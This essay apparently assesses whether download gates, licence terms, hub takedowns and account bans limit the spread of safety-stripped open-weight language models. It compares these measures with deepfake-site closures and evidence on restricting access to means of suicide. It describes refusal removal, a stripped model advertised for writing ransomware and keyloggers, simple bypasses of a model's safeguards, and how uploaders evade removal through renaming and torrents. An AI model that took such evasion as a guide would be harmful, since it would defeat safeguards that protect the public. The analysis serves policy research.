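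Copies can overtake originals simply because they are in a more convenient format, so the gate may not have driven people to the Llama copy. A similarly repackaged version of a small Qwen model was also in the top ten, while its original, which had no gate, was not. The Llama original was popular despite its gate. By May 2026 it had reached 68.6 million downloads on Hugging Face's public counter, which includes repeat downloads. The larger Llama 3.1 8B had 152.4 million, more than any other model of its size, including the ungated Qwen2.5 7B.

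Stripped versions of almost any well-known model are easy to find. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) tested refusal removal on ten original models and searched for stripped versions that other people had already published. It found them for nine. The exception, OLMo-2-32B from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is ungated but has a small following. Ten models are too few for statistics, but the result fits the theory that a model's popularity affects whether someone publishes a stripped version more than gating does.

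The author put an automatic gate on the stripped OLMo models made for the study, and acknowledges that it records who obtained the files without limiting who can.

### The leak of the first LLaMA

Meta's original LLaMA had a much stricter gate. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and said it would give the weights only to researchers, for non-commercial use, and would consider applications case by case. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said it would keep giving the model to researchers in the same way.

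The week's delay probably mattered little, because hardly anybody could have used the model in that time. LLaMA became easy to run afterwards, on 10 March, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run it on an ordinary laptop. Within days, Stanford researchers had shown how cheaply they could fine-tune the smallest version of the model to follow instructions.

The leak's effect on stripped models is less clear. The original LLaMA only continued text and had no trained refusals to remove. The chatbots that people built on it learned to refuse from examples written by ChatGPT. By May 2023, Eric Hartford, who later created the Dolphin models, had published uncensored versions of one such chatbot, trained on the same kind of examples with the refusals filtered out. A tighter gate on LLaMA might have delayed this work, perhaps until another capable open model appeared.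 Meta released one that July, Llama 2, to anyone who filled in a form.

Even after the leak, Meta's licence constrained organisations that could be identified and had something to lose. Companies could download the weights as easily as anonymous hobbyists could, but they had no right to build products on them. In the following months, two groups, OpenLLaMA and RedPajama, used large amounts of computing power on replacements that anyone could use commercially. They would have had much less reason to do this if everybody had ignored Meta's terms.

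### Terms that few people read

A click-through can make users feel bound by the licence terms only if they know what the terms are. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked some 48,000 households' browsing on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much. The licence was usually behind a link that shoppers could ignore.

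In an experiment reported in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network and showed them the terms of service as part of the process. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent less than a minute on them on average. Nearly all of them missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

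These people were buying software or joining a website, and someone about to publish a model under their own name may be more careful. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes one such case, in which the researcher withheld a stripped Gemma 2 model because Google's policy forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters. The terms stopped that release but had almost no effect on supply, because someone else had already uploaded an abliterated version of the same model to Hugging Face.

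Licence terms also tend to loosen as people adapt a model and pass it on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared models' stated licences with those of their parent models. When the licence changed, it usually went from a restrictive or commercial one to one that was more permissive or required derivatives to stay open. For example, the Llama 3 licence tends to appear near the top of a family tree and Apache 2.0 further down.

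Some of these changes break the original model's licence terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply. Carelessness may also play a part. The same study found that model descriptions get shorter with each generation of derived models and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so a wrong licence may often be a default that nobody corrected. Either way, the next user sees a permissive label and no sign of the original restrictions.

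Many developers impose no restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% had a standard permissive licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' pages don't mention it.

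### What happened to Celera's genes

The most encouraging evidence for light gates comes from outside computing. Around 2000, Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. For up to two years, some genes were available only in Celera's data, until the public project sequenced them too. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) compared about 1,700 such genes with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and the affected genes had still not caught up years after the terms lapsed.

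The terms for academics were rather like a click-through, since they could use the data free of charge and publish their findings if they agreed not to pass the data on. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence with Celera, which was much more demanding. Williams found less scientific publishing on these genes as well as fewer diagnostic tests, so the effect was not confined to companies. But the commercial terms might also have deterred university scientists who hoped to develop a test eventually. The 20% to 30% estimate therefore covers the combined effect of both sets of terms, and the terms resembling a click-through may account for only a little of it.

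Legal restrictions do not always have this effect. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no measurable effect on later research on those genes. A patent restricts what people may do with a gene but leaves the information public. Celera restricted access to the data itself, which is closer to what a download gate does.

Two differences between gene scientists and people who strip AI models suggest that a gate would reduce stripping by less than a quarter. Scientists publish under their own names and have employers who care about contracts, while many makers of stripped models use pseudonyms. Scientists could also switch to one of thousands of other genes, whereas someone who wants a stripped Llama has a particular model in mind.

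Even if a gate stopped 25% of the people who would otherwise publish a stripped version, it would change little for popular models. If 40 people would have published one, 30 still would. The effect is larger for an obscure model. Suppose people act independently and would publish an average of one stripped version per obscure model. The chance that such a model has no stripped version is then about 37%, and a gate that cut the average by a quarter would raise that chance to 47%.

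The research that declined in the Celera case was useful, and a gate on AI models will likewise discourage people who respect licence terms. The students whom Meta turned away are a small example. A developer could lose a fifth of the legitimate work on a model while barely reducing the number of people running stripped copies.

### What a gate provides besides delay

In 2023 Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who has written widely on how companies release AI models, held that gated models can leak but that gating still raises barriers. The leak of LLaMA supports the first claim. Whether the second holds depends on what the barrier is supposed to stop, and a gate can be worth having even if it stops very few downloads.

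One benefit of a gate is a record of which accounts obtained the model and when. After a leak from a small group of approved researchers, this record narrows the search for the source considerably. For a model with millions of downloads and automatic approval, it is little more than a list of unchecked email addresses. The developer can still use it to warn people who run the model about a dangerous flaw, which would be impossible if they had downloaded it anonymously.

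A click-through also strengthens the developer's legal position. Chae and colleagues explain that a standard open-source licence grants permission and takes effect without anyone accepting it, whereas a policy that forbids certain uses generally needs the user's agreement. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely linked to, but a user who clicks "Agree" has consented to them. The user's consent matters more for AI models than for ordinary software, because copyright may not protect a model's weights, and the developer would then have to rely on a contract.

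The contract has the same weakness as the gate, since a person who downloads a re-uploaded copy never clicked to accept it. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* addresses this by declaring that anyone who uses the model has agreed to the terms, but Chae and colleagues' reasoning suggests a court might not accept that if the user had never seen them. The developer's best targets are businesses that sell access to a stripped model, because they are easy to find and have money to lose. Lin, Li and colleagues found many commercial sites breaking licences, which suggests that developers have not pursued these targets very hard.

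Finally, a developer can use a gate to tell users the licence terms before they download. Hugging Face's form has room for a plain sentence saying that the licence forbids removing the safeguards, which would take a few seconds to read. A developer could easily test whether the sentence deters anyone by showing it to a random half of applicants and later counting how many in each half published a stripped version.

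## Removals and bans by hosting platforms: what happened afterwards

When a hub deletes a model, it stops every download from that page, which no gate does. Copies usually remain elsewhere, so a removal reduces use only if people fail to find them or don't bother to look. Nobody appears to have compared a model's downloads before its removal with the downloads of all its copies afterwards in published figures, which would show how often this happens. The best-measured case is the closure of a deepfake website in 2025. Researchers found more activity on other sites afterwards than they expected, but they counted forum posts rather than models.

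### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator from 2022. Its publisher, Runway, deleted it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, and other people re-uploaded it there. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models created on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A page named "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, behind the language model DeepSeek-R1, and another named "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" came fifth with 1.1%. Both must be copies, because Runway's own page was already nearly two years old in August 2024.

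These figures probably overstate how many people looked for a replacement. The ranking leaves out models more than a year old to reduce automatic traffic, but an old model on a new page counts as new, so its automatic traffic is included. Somebody still had to enter the new address in the software that fetches the model, which is a small one-time friction.

We can't tell whether total downloads fell, because we have no figure, counted the same way, for the last months of Runway's page. This removal was also about as easy for copiers as one can be. Hugging Face did not ban the model when Runway withdrew its page, so copies could keep the name people were already searching for.

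### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In August 2024, Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people, and in May 2025 it extended the ban to the whole site. The news site 404 Media attributed the wider ban to pressure from payment processors. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) links Civitai's policy changes that spring to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, an American law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. Both pressures may have mattered. Civitai paused card payments on 23 May and turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

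404 Media then reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai five months before the ban, so at most about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have gone to places 404 Media did not examine.

The re-uploaded models could still account for most of the use. At Civitai's average of about 430 downloads per celebrity model, 5,000 models would account for about 2.2 million of the 14.9 million downloads. If people saved the most popular models first, the share would be much higher. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. The ban probably did more to hold back new models, because their makers lost access to a site with 12 to 13 million visitors a month.

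Download figures from after the ban don't seem to be available for either site. Longpre and colleagues' weekly download history could fill part of the gap. It runs to August 2025, so it covers up to three months after the models were re-uploaded to Hugging Face, at least for models with 200 or more downloads.

In Civitai's paid requests, called "Bounties", a user offers a reward for a picture or a model, and other users compete to supply it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model and a human reviewer to identify 323 that asked for depictions of real people. Of these, 289 targeted women and 24 were openly sexual.

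Civitai displays a notice on some requests that involve a real person. The notice permits only work-safe images for non-commercial use and gives the person a way to ask for the request's removal. It was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual deepfake requests (about 42%) and from about 43 of the other 299 requests (14.4%).

The 14 sexual requests that displayed the notice may be a worse sign than those that didn't. Either the site's software or the requester had identified them as involving a real person, yet they stayed up even though the notice forbade the requested content.

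The researchers probably missed some sexual requests. The OpenAI model that helped sort them rejected explicit pictures, so for requests with explicit examples it processed only the titles and descriptions. A request with innocent examples can also lead to pornography. Most requests on the site were for LoRA adapters, which the buyer can reuse and pass on, and 84% of all requests already had a winner when the researchers collected them. Deleting a request then would leave the adapter in circulation.

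Ghosh and colleagues report that requests for real people continued after the August 2024 ban. They give only a total for the whole period, so the ban could have cut requests sharply or hardly at all. Their data also end four months before Civitai extended the ban to the rest of the site. Enforcement might not need to reach many people, since the most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the deepfake requests.

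### Hugging Face and stripped language models

Hugging Face has no comparable ban on safety-stripped language models. Its rule against models designed for cyberattacks depends on the maker's intent, which the company has to judge largely from the model's title and description.

The title of the stripped GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face took down in October 2026 had made this easy by stating the model's purpose. In November, Stokel-Walker found several others that seemed to break the same rule. One maker described a stripped GLM-5.3 as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Another version by the deleted model's creator stayed up under a tamer title. It refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the creator's own tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and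 left the others.

Someone who wanted a safety-stripped GLM-5.3 lost very little when the model was deleted, because the nearest substitute, from the same creator, stayed available. There are no published download figures for either model.

Deleting every stripped copy would still have left the original GLM-5.3 available. Fasano and colleagues often bypassed its safeguards with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

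A much larger group of stripped models disappeared from Hugging Face along with Triangle104, an account that repackaged other people's models for home computers. 10a Labs had counted 936 compressed copies of stripped models on the account, 11% of all those it found. The owner chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring, and stripped models made up about three-quarters of the account's output. The account disappeared after 10a Labs finished collecting its data in early March 2026. 10a Labs does not report whether Hugging Face or the owner deleted it, so this may not have been a ban.

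10a Labs argues that such removals barely reduce supply, because other copies remain. This is plausible, but it did not check how many of the 936 models that Triangle104 had repackaged still had a compressed copy elsewhere. Leaving aside the unusually popular huihui-ai, each original had about 1.9 compressed copies on average. If repackagers had chosen models at random, roughly 170 of the 936 (about 18%) would have had no other compressed copy. The true number could be much higher or lower, depending on how much Triangle104's choices overlapped with those of other repackagers.

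Those 170 models would not have disappeared either, because the full-size originals belong to other accounts and anyone with suitable software can compress them again. Until somebody does, a person with an ordinary laptop has to compress the original themselves or choose a different stripped model. Most would probably choose a different one, given how many there are.

Triangle104's disappearance could still be a useful natural experiment. Researchers could compare downloads of the originals that lost their only compressed copy with downloads of similar originals that kept one. Downloads of the first group would rise if people went back to the full-size originals. Without such a rise, people probably switched to another model or gave up.

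Hugging Face also came under pressure in July 2026, when AI Forensics urged it to strengthen its moderation of tools that undress people in images, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). In September, the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the hub would remain open and continue to support open-weight models from every builder.

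The October takedown came a month after that announcement, but one removal is not evidence of a stricter policy. There seems to be no public record of a change in the rules or in the number of takedowns. The sale could make moderation stricter, because Nvidia has a larger reputation to protect than Hugging Face did, or looser, because Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models.

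### The closure of MrDeepfakes

In February 2018, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers where people swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. Many members moved to a new site, MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The new site hosted the videos and helped people to make them, and DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, directed its users there for technical support. The ban had helped to create a site dedicated to deepfakes, which lasted seven years.

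Ding and colleagues compare this pattern to whack-a-mole, because when one image, model or app is taken down, another soon appears. They want campaigners and lawmakers to consider the whole system of datasets, models, apps, search engines, hosts and payment firms, and to study how action against one part affects the others. The comparison describes availability well, but a successor site shows only that some people moved, not how many of the 90,000 subscribers stopped.

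Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to measure what happened when MrDeepfakes closed. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so the researchers treated them as one. They followed activity on the anonymous message board 4chan and two sex forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They call the forums Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

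The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure. Each site has sections for deepfakes and sections for other kinds of pornography, which the two events should not have affected. The researchers looked for a weighted mixture of the other sections, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, whose weekly post counts matched those of the deepfake section before the events. They then used the same mixture to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have had afterwards if the events had not happened. The apparent effect is the difference between this estimate and the real count.

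To check whether chance could explain the difference, they repeated the calculation for every other section as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its estimate afterwards, relative to the gap beforehand. If the deepfake section had been unaffected, it would have had about a 4% chance (1 in 27) of ranking first.

| Site and section | Typical posts a week | Difference from estimate, posts a week | Rank |
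|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | About 1,500 | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| 4chan, adult requests | About 10,000 | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | About 900 | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | About 200 | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | About 500 | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The typical figures are averages over the whole study. Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than the estimate, and the "AI-generated" section of Website B gained 11. Newly active contributors were those who had not posted in the previous two months, so some were returning users.

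The last two rows are null results because several unaffected sections differed from their estimates by at least as much. The fall in "Celebrities" may also reflect a change in labeling, since users of Website B choose their own labels and may have wanted to avoid one that was attracting attention. The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests because, with only ten sections to compare, the requests section had a 10% chance of ranking first by luck. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days in April and was still recovering when the House voted.

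On 4chan, the researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the requests section and found that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as the posters' girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Website A allows deepfakes only of adults with some degree of fame, so the two sites expose different people to harm.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites and did not suppress it. Their data show more clearly that activity was not suppressed than that these two events moved it. On Website A, posts began to rise above the estimate in mid-March and were clearly above it by mid-April, before either event. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the American law or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March.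 When they moved the start date to that deadline, the average gap grew slightly, to 763 posts a week. This shows that the rise was real but does not establish what caused it.

The rise also looks too large to consist mainly of former MrDeepfakes users. An earlier study had counted 48,734 posts and 1,880 contributors on that site. Over seven years, that is about 134 posts a week, less than a fifth of Website A's gain. Website A's extra contributors add up to about 2,600 over the 23 weeks after the vote, more than MrDeepfakes had in total. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end and its posts may not be equivalent to those on a forum.

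General growth in AI image-making is a likely alternative explanation. The comparison sections contained other pornography, so they would not reflect better image generators or more people learning to use them. If posts in the deepfake sections would have risen in 2025 anyway, the method would wrongly attribute that growth to the law and the closure. The two events could even have made that growth smaller. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that other causes could remain. A better comparison would use AI images that don't depict real people.

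They also saw no sign that the three sites were taking deepfakes down. The result therefore shows what happened when one large site closed and the others carried on. A law that the other sites had to obey might work better. Earlier research on bans is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which a ban reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed it, and others in which users stayed active somewhere less visible.

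The study counted forum posts, and models may be even harder to suppress than forums. A forum's value lies in its members, so it recovers only if many people move to the same new place. One person can restore a model by uploading it again, and it works just as well on an obscure site. However, a new forum post shows that somebody is active, while a re-uploaded model may go unused.

### Acting on a few repackagers

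Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs count, which makes them obvious targets for a hub. mradermacher made 36%, Triangle104 made 11% and RichardErkhov made 4%. RichardErkhov's owner identifies himself as a member of mradermacher's team, so the 52% came from two operations. Now that Triangle104 has gone, that team would have about 45% of the remaining copies.

That is the team's share of files, but its share of use is probably smaller. In Sokhansanj's count, mradermacher had only 21% of recorded downloads.

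Closing the accounts would also remove many harmless models. Only 364 of RichardErkhov's more than 26,000 models are stripped copies, and about a fifth of mradermacher's models are not stripped. Hugging Face could instead delete only the stripped copies and ask the owners to stop making them. The owners might well agree, at least those for whom stripped models are a sideline, since they would otherwise risk losing an established account.

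Replacing the repackagers would not take rare skills. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that had repackaged a stripped model, and one of the five largest is an automated service run by three people. The makers of stripped models could also compress their own models, as about a quarter already do. This work has to be done only once for each model.

A replacement would still lack some of mradermacher's advantages, because people already know its request page and have reason to trust its files. If the account closed, new compressed copies of popular models would probably appear within days, but copies of obscure models might take much longer or never appear. The effect on use would depend on how many people want a particular obscure model and would not accept a popular one instead.

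A hub might achieve more by making stripped models harder to find. If Hugging Face refused any model with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its title or tags, makers would rename their models, and newcomers who searched for those words would find nothing. Unlike the work of repackaging, this friction would fall on each user, because each person would have to learn the new names from somewhere. Forums and lists of links would soon reduce this friction, and the renaming would make the models harder for researchers to count.

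Ollama's library is another chokepoint, and for applications it may matter more than the repackagers. If Ollama removed the popular Dolphin models, developers could still get the same files from Hugging Face with a little more effort. Nobody has tested how many would do so, and existing applications could keep running on copies their users already have.

Some people are already preparing for removals. One file-sharing site offers open models as torrents, which users' computers pass directly to one another, and advertises that nobody can ever take them down. Its recent listings include a language model with "Heretic" in its name. However, a torrented file is available only while somebody keeps sharing it. The popular models that are hardest to remove from the hubs are therefore also the most likely to survive as torrents, while an obscure model could remain listed long after the last person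 stopped sharing it.

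## Restricting access to means of suicide: the public health evidence

Suicide research counts deaths, whereas studies of platform bans mostly count posts and files, which are a poor guide to harm. Governments and local authorities have often made one method of suicide harder to reach, usually for a whole population and from a known date. Public health specialists call this means restriction. Official statistics record suicides by method, so researchers can check directly whether people switched to another. Means restriction provides the strongest evidence that a barrier can save lives even when people could get round it. However, some of its best-known successes removed a dangerous product altogether, so they are weaker evidence about small frictions.

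Anyone having suicidal thoughts can talk to a trained listener at any hour by calling 116 123 in Britain and Ireland or 988 in the United States and Canada.

### What 20 reviews found

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, brought together 20 systematic reviews, which covered 179 separate studies in 32 countries.

| Restriction | Deaths by the targeted method | Signs of substitution |
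|---|---|---|
| Barriers at known sites | Large falls at the site, sometimes to zero | Mixed; some movement to other sites |
| Pesticide bans | Down 28% to 61% in the better recent studies | Limited; suicides by all methods fell 7% to 45% |
| Less poisonous household gas | Down in every country with usable figures | Other methods rose in several countries |
| Smaller packs of painkillers | Mixed results, though hospital admissions fell | Little sign of any |
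| Firearm restrictions | Small falls, from weak studies | Unclear |

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. Two serious flaws were enough for that rating, so it sounds worse than it is. The most common flaws were not registering a plan in advance and not listing the excluded studies. Few researchers registered such plans before 2011, when a register for them opened.

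The design of the underlying studies is a bigger concern. Researchers can't randomly assign safer bridges to towns, so most studies compare deaths before and after a change, and something else may have changed at the same time. The number of reviews also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Ten reviews of barriers drew on only 22 studies between them and repeatedly covered the same few sites.

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues, 2011) gives three reasons why a barrier might work. Suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can outlast the period of greatest danger. Many people also have a particular method in mind and do not readily switch to another. Those who do switch are more likely to survive if the new method is less lethal, so restriction can save lives even if everyone makes another attempt.

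### Britain's gas supply

From the late 1950s, suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous gas piped into British homes with a safer kind. In England and Wales, the rate of suicide by domestic gas fell by more than 80% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and the rate for all methods fell by a third. These figures come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies.

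Researchers disagree about how much people switched to other methods. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* states that the British decline came without a compensating rise in other methods. In the figures above, suicide by other methods rose by about 5%, which offset only a thirteenth of the fall in gas deaths. But in Lim and colleagues' standard comparison, which uses another study and different years, it rose by 28%. Starting from the 1962–63 rates, a rise that large would have offset about two-fifths of the fall in gas deaths, but total suicides would still have fallen by about a quarter.

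The same change had less encouraging results elsewhere. In Scotland, deaths by gas fell by 95% but total suicides fell by only 10%, because a rise in other methods offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas deaths. Total suicides rose by 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium. Substitution can't explain most of the Belgian rise, since the increase in other methods was nearly ten times the fall in gas deaths. Something else was driving suicide up, and it could have done so in Scotland too. Sarchiapone and colleagues list Japan and Australia among the countries where total suicides fell after the change, but the totals rose by 20% and 17% in Lim and colleagues' figures.

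Lim and colleagues compared 29 restrictions on gases, pesticides and medicines to see whether larger falls in suicides by the targeted method went with larger rises in suicides by other methods. They found no significant relationship and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental. The finding rules out one-for-one replacement as the normal result. It is weaker evidence against partial substitution, because rates for other methods varied so much for unrelated reasons that a moderate effect would be hard to see.

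*Suicide epidemics* examines the reverse of restriction, in three periods when a newly available method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. With men and women treated separately, total suicide rates rose in five of the six comparisons. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, deaths by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000 while deaths by all other methods fell by only 0.9, so most of the deaths by the new method seem to have been additional. The Great Depression may have hidden some substitution by pushing up suicide of every kind. Still, this is a rare measurement of what happens when a means becomes easier to reach, which is the effect people fear from convenience tooling.

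The gas change was hardly a friction, because the supplier made the product in every home safer rather than harder to get. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model that never learned the dangerous material, for example because its developer filtered the training data. Gating access to a model is a very different measure, because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Sri Lanka's pesticides

Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the early 1990s, and most of the deaths were from self-poisoning. The government began banning the most toxic pesticides in 1984, with an important round of bans in 1995 and others in 1998 and around 2010. Farmers could still buy less toxic products. According to Lim and colleagues, the total suicide rate fell by 56% between 1995 and 2005. In one of the studies they reviewed, there were 19,800 fewer suicides in the decade from 1996 than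 in the decade before.

*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) used police records to track suicide rates by method. Deaths from self-poisoning fell from 42 per 100,000 people in 1994–96 to 11 in 2010–12. The main alternative method rose from 3 per 100,000 in the mid-1970s to 8 in 2010–12. Even if that entire rise came from people switching methods, it offset only about a sixth of the fall.

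The bans seem to have worked mainly by making self-poisoning more survivable rather than by preventing it. Between 2004 and 2010, hospital admissions for poisoning of all kinds rose by 41% among men and 56% among women, while the share of pesticide patients who died in hospital roughly halved.

The bans can't account for the entire decline. Suicide among people aged 17 to 25 began falling in the early 1980s, around the time of the first ban and long before the 1995 round. Earlier work found no sign that unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce or the civil war explained the national trend, which strengthens the case that the bans reduced suicides but doesn't prove it.

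Some countries required buyers of certain pesticides to hold an occupational licence. After Britain did this for one product in 1972, annual suicides involving it rose from between 5 and 10 to 30 within about five years. After Finland introduced a licence for another product in 1960, however, deaths fell by 63%, with no change in suicides by other methods. These are small numbers, but Lim and colleagues conclude that bans worked more reliably than licences. A likely reason is that licensed farmers still take the product home, and a check on the buyer does little to control what happens to it there. Sarchiapone and colleagues report that three-quarters of people who poisoned themselves with pesticides used a supply in or near the home.

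### Barriers at bridges and other known sites

Barriers on bridges work very well at the site itself, even though a person could still go to another high place. One high-quality review in Steeg and colleagues' overview pooled 12 studies and found that suicides at sites with barriers fell by 91%.

Researchers disagree about how restricting access to a suicide hotspot affects suicides elsewhere. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) collected results from individual cities, and these vary widely.

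| Place | Suicides at the site | Suicides elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, one bridge | From 9.3 a year to none | Rose at other sites, leaving the city's total for the method unchanged |
| Washington, one bridge | From 3.7 a year to 0.2 | Almost unchanged at a nearby bridge (1.7 a year, then 2.0) |
| Bern, one terrace | None after the city installed a net | City total for the method 44, against 95 expected |
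| Hong Kong, underground stations | From 38 in five years to 7 on the network that installed platform doors | Almost unchanged on the network without them (13, then 15) |

Auckland is an unusually good test because the city removed a suicide barrier from a bridge and later installed a better barrier. Suicides at the bridge rose from one a year to about three after the first barrier was removed, and stopped after the second was installed. This is strong evidence that the barriers reduced suicides at the bridge. But the number of suicides by the same method across the whole city did not change, so the data are not evidence that the barriers saved lives.

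In an earlier pooled analysis that Lim and colleagues cite, suicides fell by 86% at protected sites and rose by 44% at nearby unprotected ones. Suicides by that method fell by 28% overall because the protected sites had started with more deaths. A later analysis of seven studies found no significant rise at other sites, but its best estimate was a 46% rise, with a plausible range from a 16% fall to a 154% rise. The number of deaths was too small to rule out substantial movement between sites.

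Economists who evaluate such measures have to assume what share of the people stopped will try another method. Ryen and Vimefall (2025), in *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, found assumptions ranging from none to 100%. The evaluation that assumed 100% was of a barrier on an American bridge, and it still found the barrier highly cost-effective because more people survive the other methods.

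A barrier can also give other people time to act. In Bristol, deaths at one bridge halved after fencing was installed, although incidents there stayed at about 40 a year. Staff said the fence gave them time to step in. The city had also installed cameras and widened the staff's duties, so the drop in deaths can't be attributed to the fence alone.

### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998, the British government limited the number of paracetamol tablets that a shop could sell in one pack. Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that can fatally damage the liver in overdose. Pharmacies could sell larger packs than other shops, and retailers voluntarily limited how much a customer could buy at once. A determined person could still go to a second shop, which took a few minutes. This makes the law the closest case here to a light access restriction on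 an AI model.

In December 1998, Cranney, Cranney and Stubbs pointed out in *Limitation of over the counter sales of paracetamol* that people could still buy several packs, and predicted that the policy would probably not reduce suicide. The first results suggested that it did. Hawton and Simkin reported in *UK Legislation on Analgesic Packs* that suicides involving paracetamol and aspirin-type drugs fell by 22% in the year after the law changed and stayed lower for the next two years.

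Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, confirmed that paracetamol deaths fell but doubted that the law was the cause. They fitted one trend line to deaths in England and Wales before the law and another to deaths after it, and looked for a sudden step or a change of slope. The annual rate of paracetamol deaths showed a clear step down of 2.7 per million people, from a peak of 8.8. Deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in much the same way, and if people were taking fewer overdoses of every kind, paracetamol deaths would have fallen without the law.

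Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that these were poor comparisons. The law covered aspirin too, so a fall in aspirin deaths counts in its favour. Antidepressant deaths probably fell because doctors were switching patients to safer drugs. They added that failing to prove an effect is different from proving there was none. They concluded that the law probably helped, but much less than its supporters had hoped, because shops and customers did not always follow it. In one London study, 46% of people who came to hospital after an overdose had bought their tablets in a way that went against the spirit of the law.

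The longest follow-up of the law, *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013), used data up to the end of 2009. It estimated that there were 765 fewer suicides and open-verdict deaths from paracetamol in just over 11 years than earlier trends predicted, a fall of 43%. A more cautious method, which assumed that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, gave a fall of 36%. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61%, but that result was not statistically significant under the cautious method.

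Two checks by Gunnell and colleagues leave room for doubt. Deaths from other drugs also fell by 25%, although without a sudden drop in 1998. Adjusting for this hardly changed their estimate. Under the harsher assumption that paracetamol deaths would have fallen by the same 25% without the law, the law would account for about 320 fewer deaths. When they moved the starting date back nine months, to when manufacturers began changing the packs, the downward trend remained but the sudden drop disappeared.

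The same law had no visible benefit in Scotland. Bateman and Gorman, in *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death*, found that paracetamol's share of deaths from poisoning in hospital rose by about a third, as did its share of poisoning cases in most age groups. They concluded that the law had not reduced deaths. Scotland has about a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so chance affects its figures more, but a highly effective law should still have shown some effect there.

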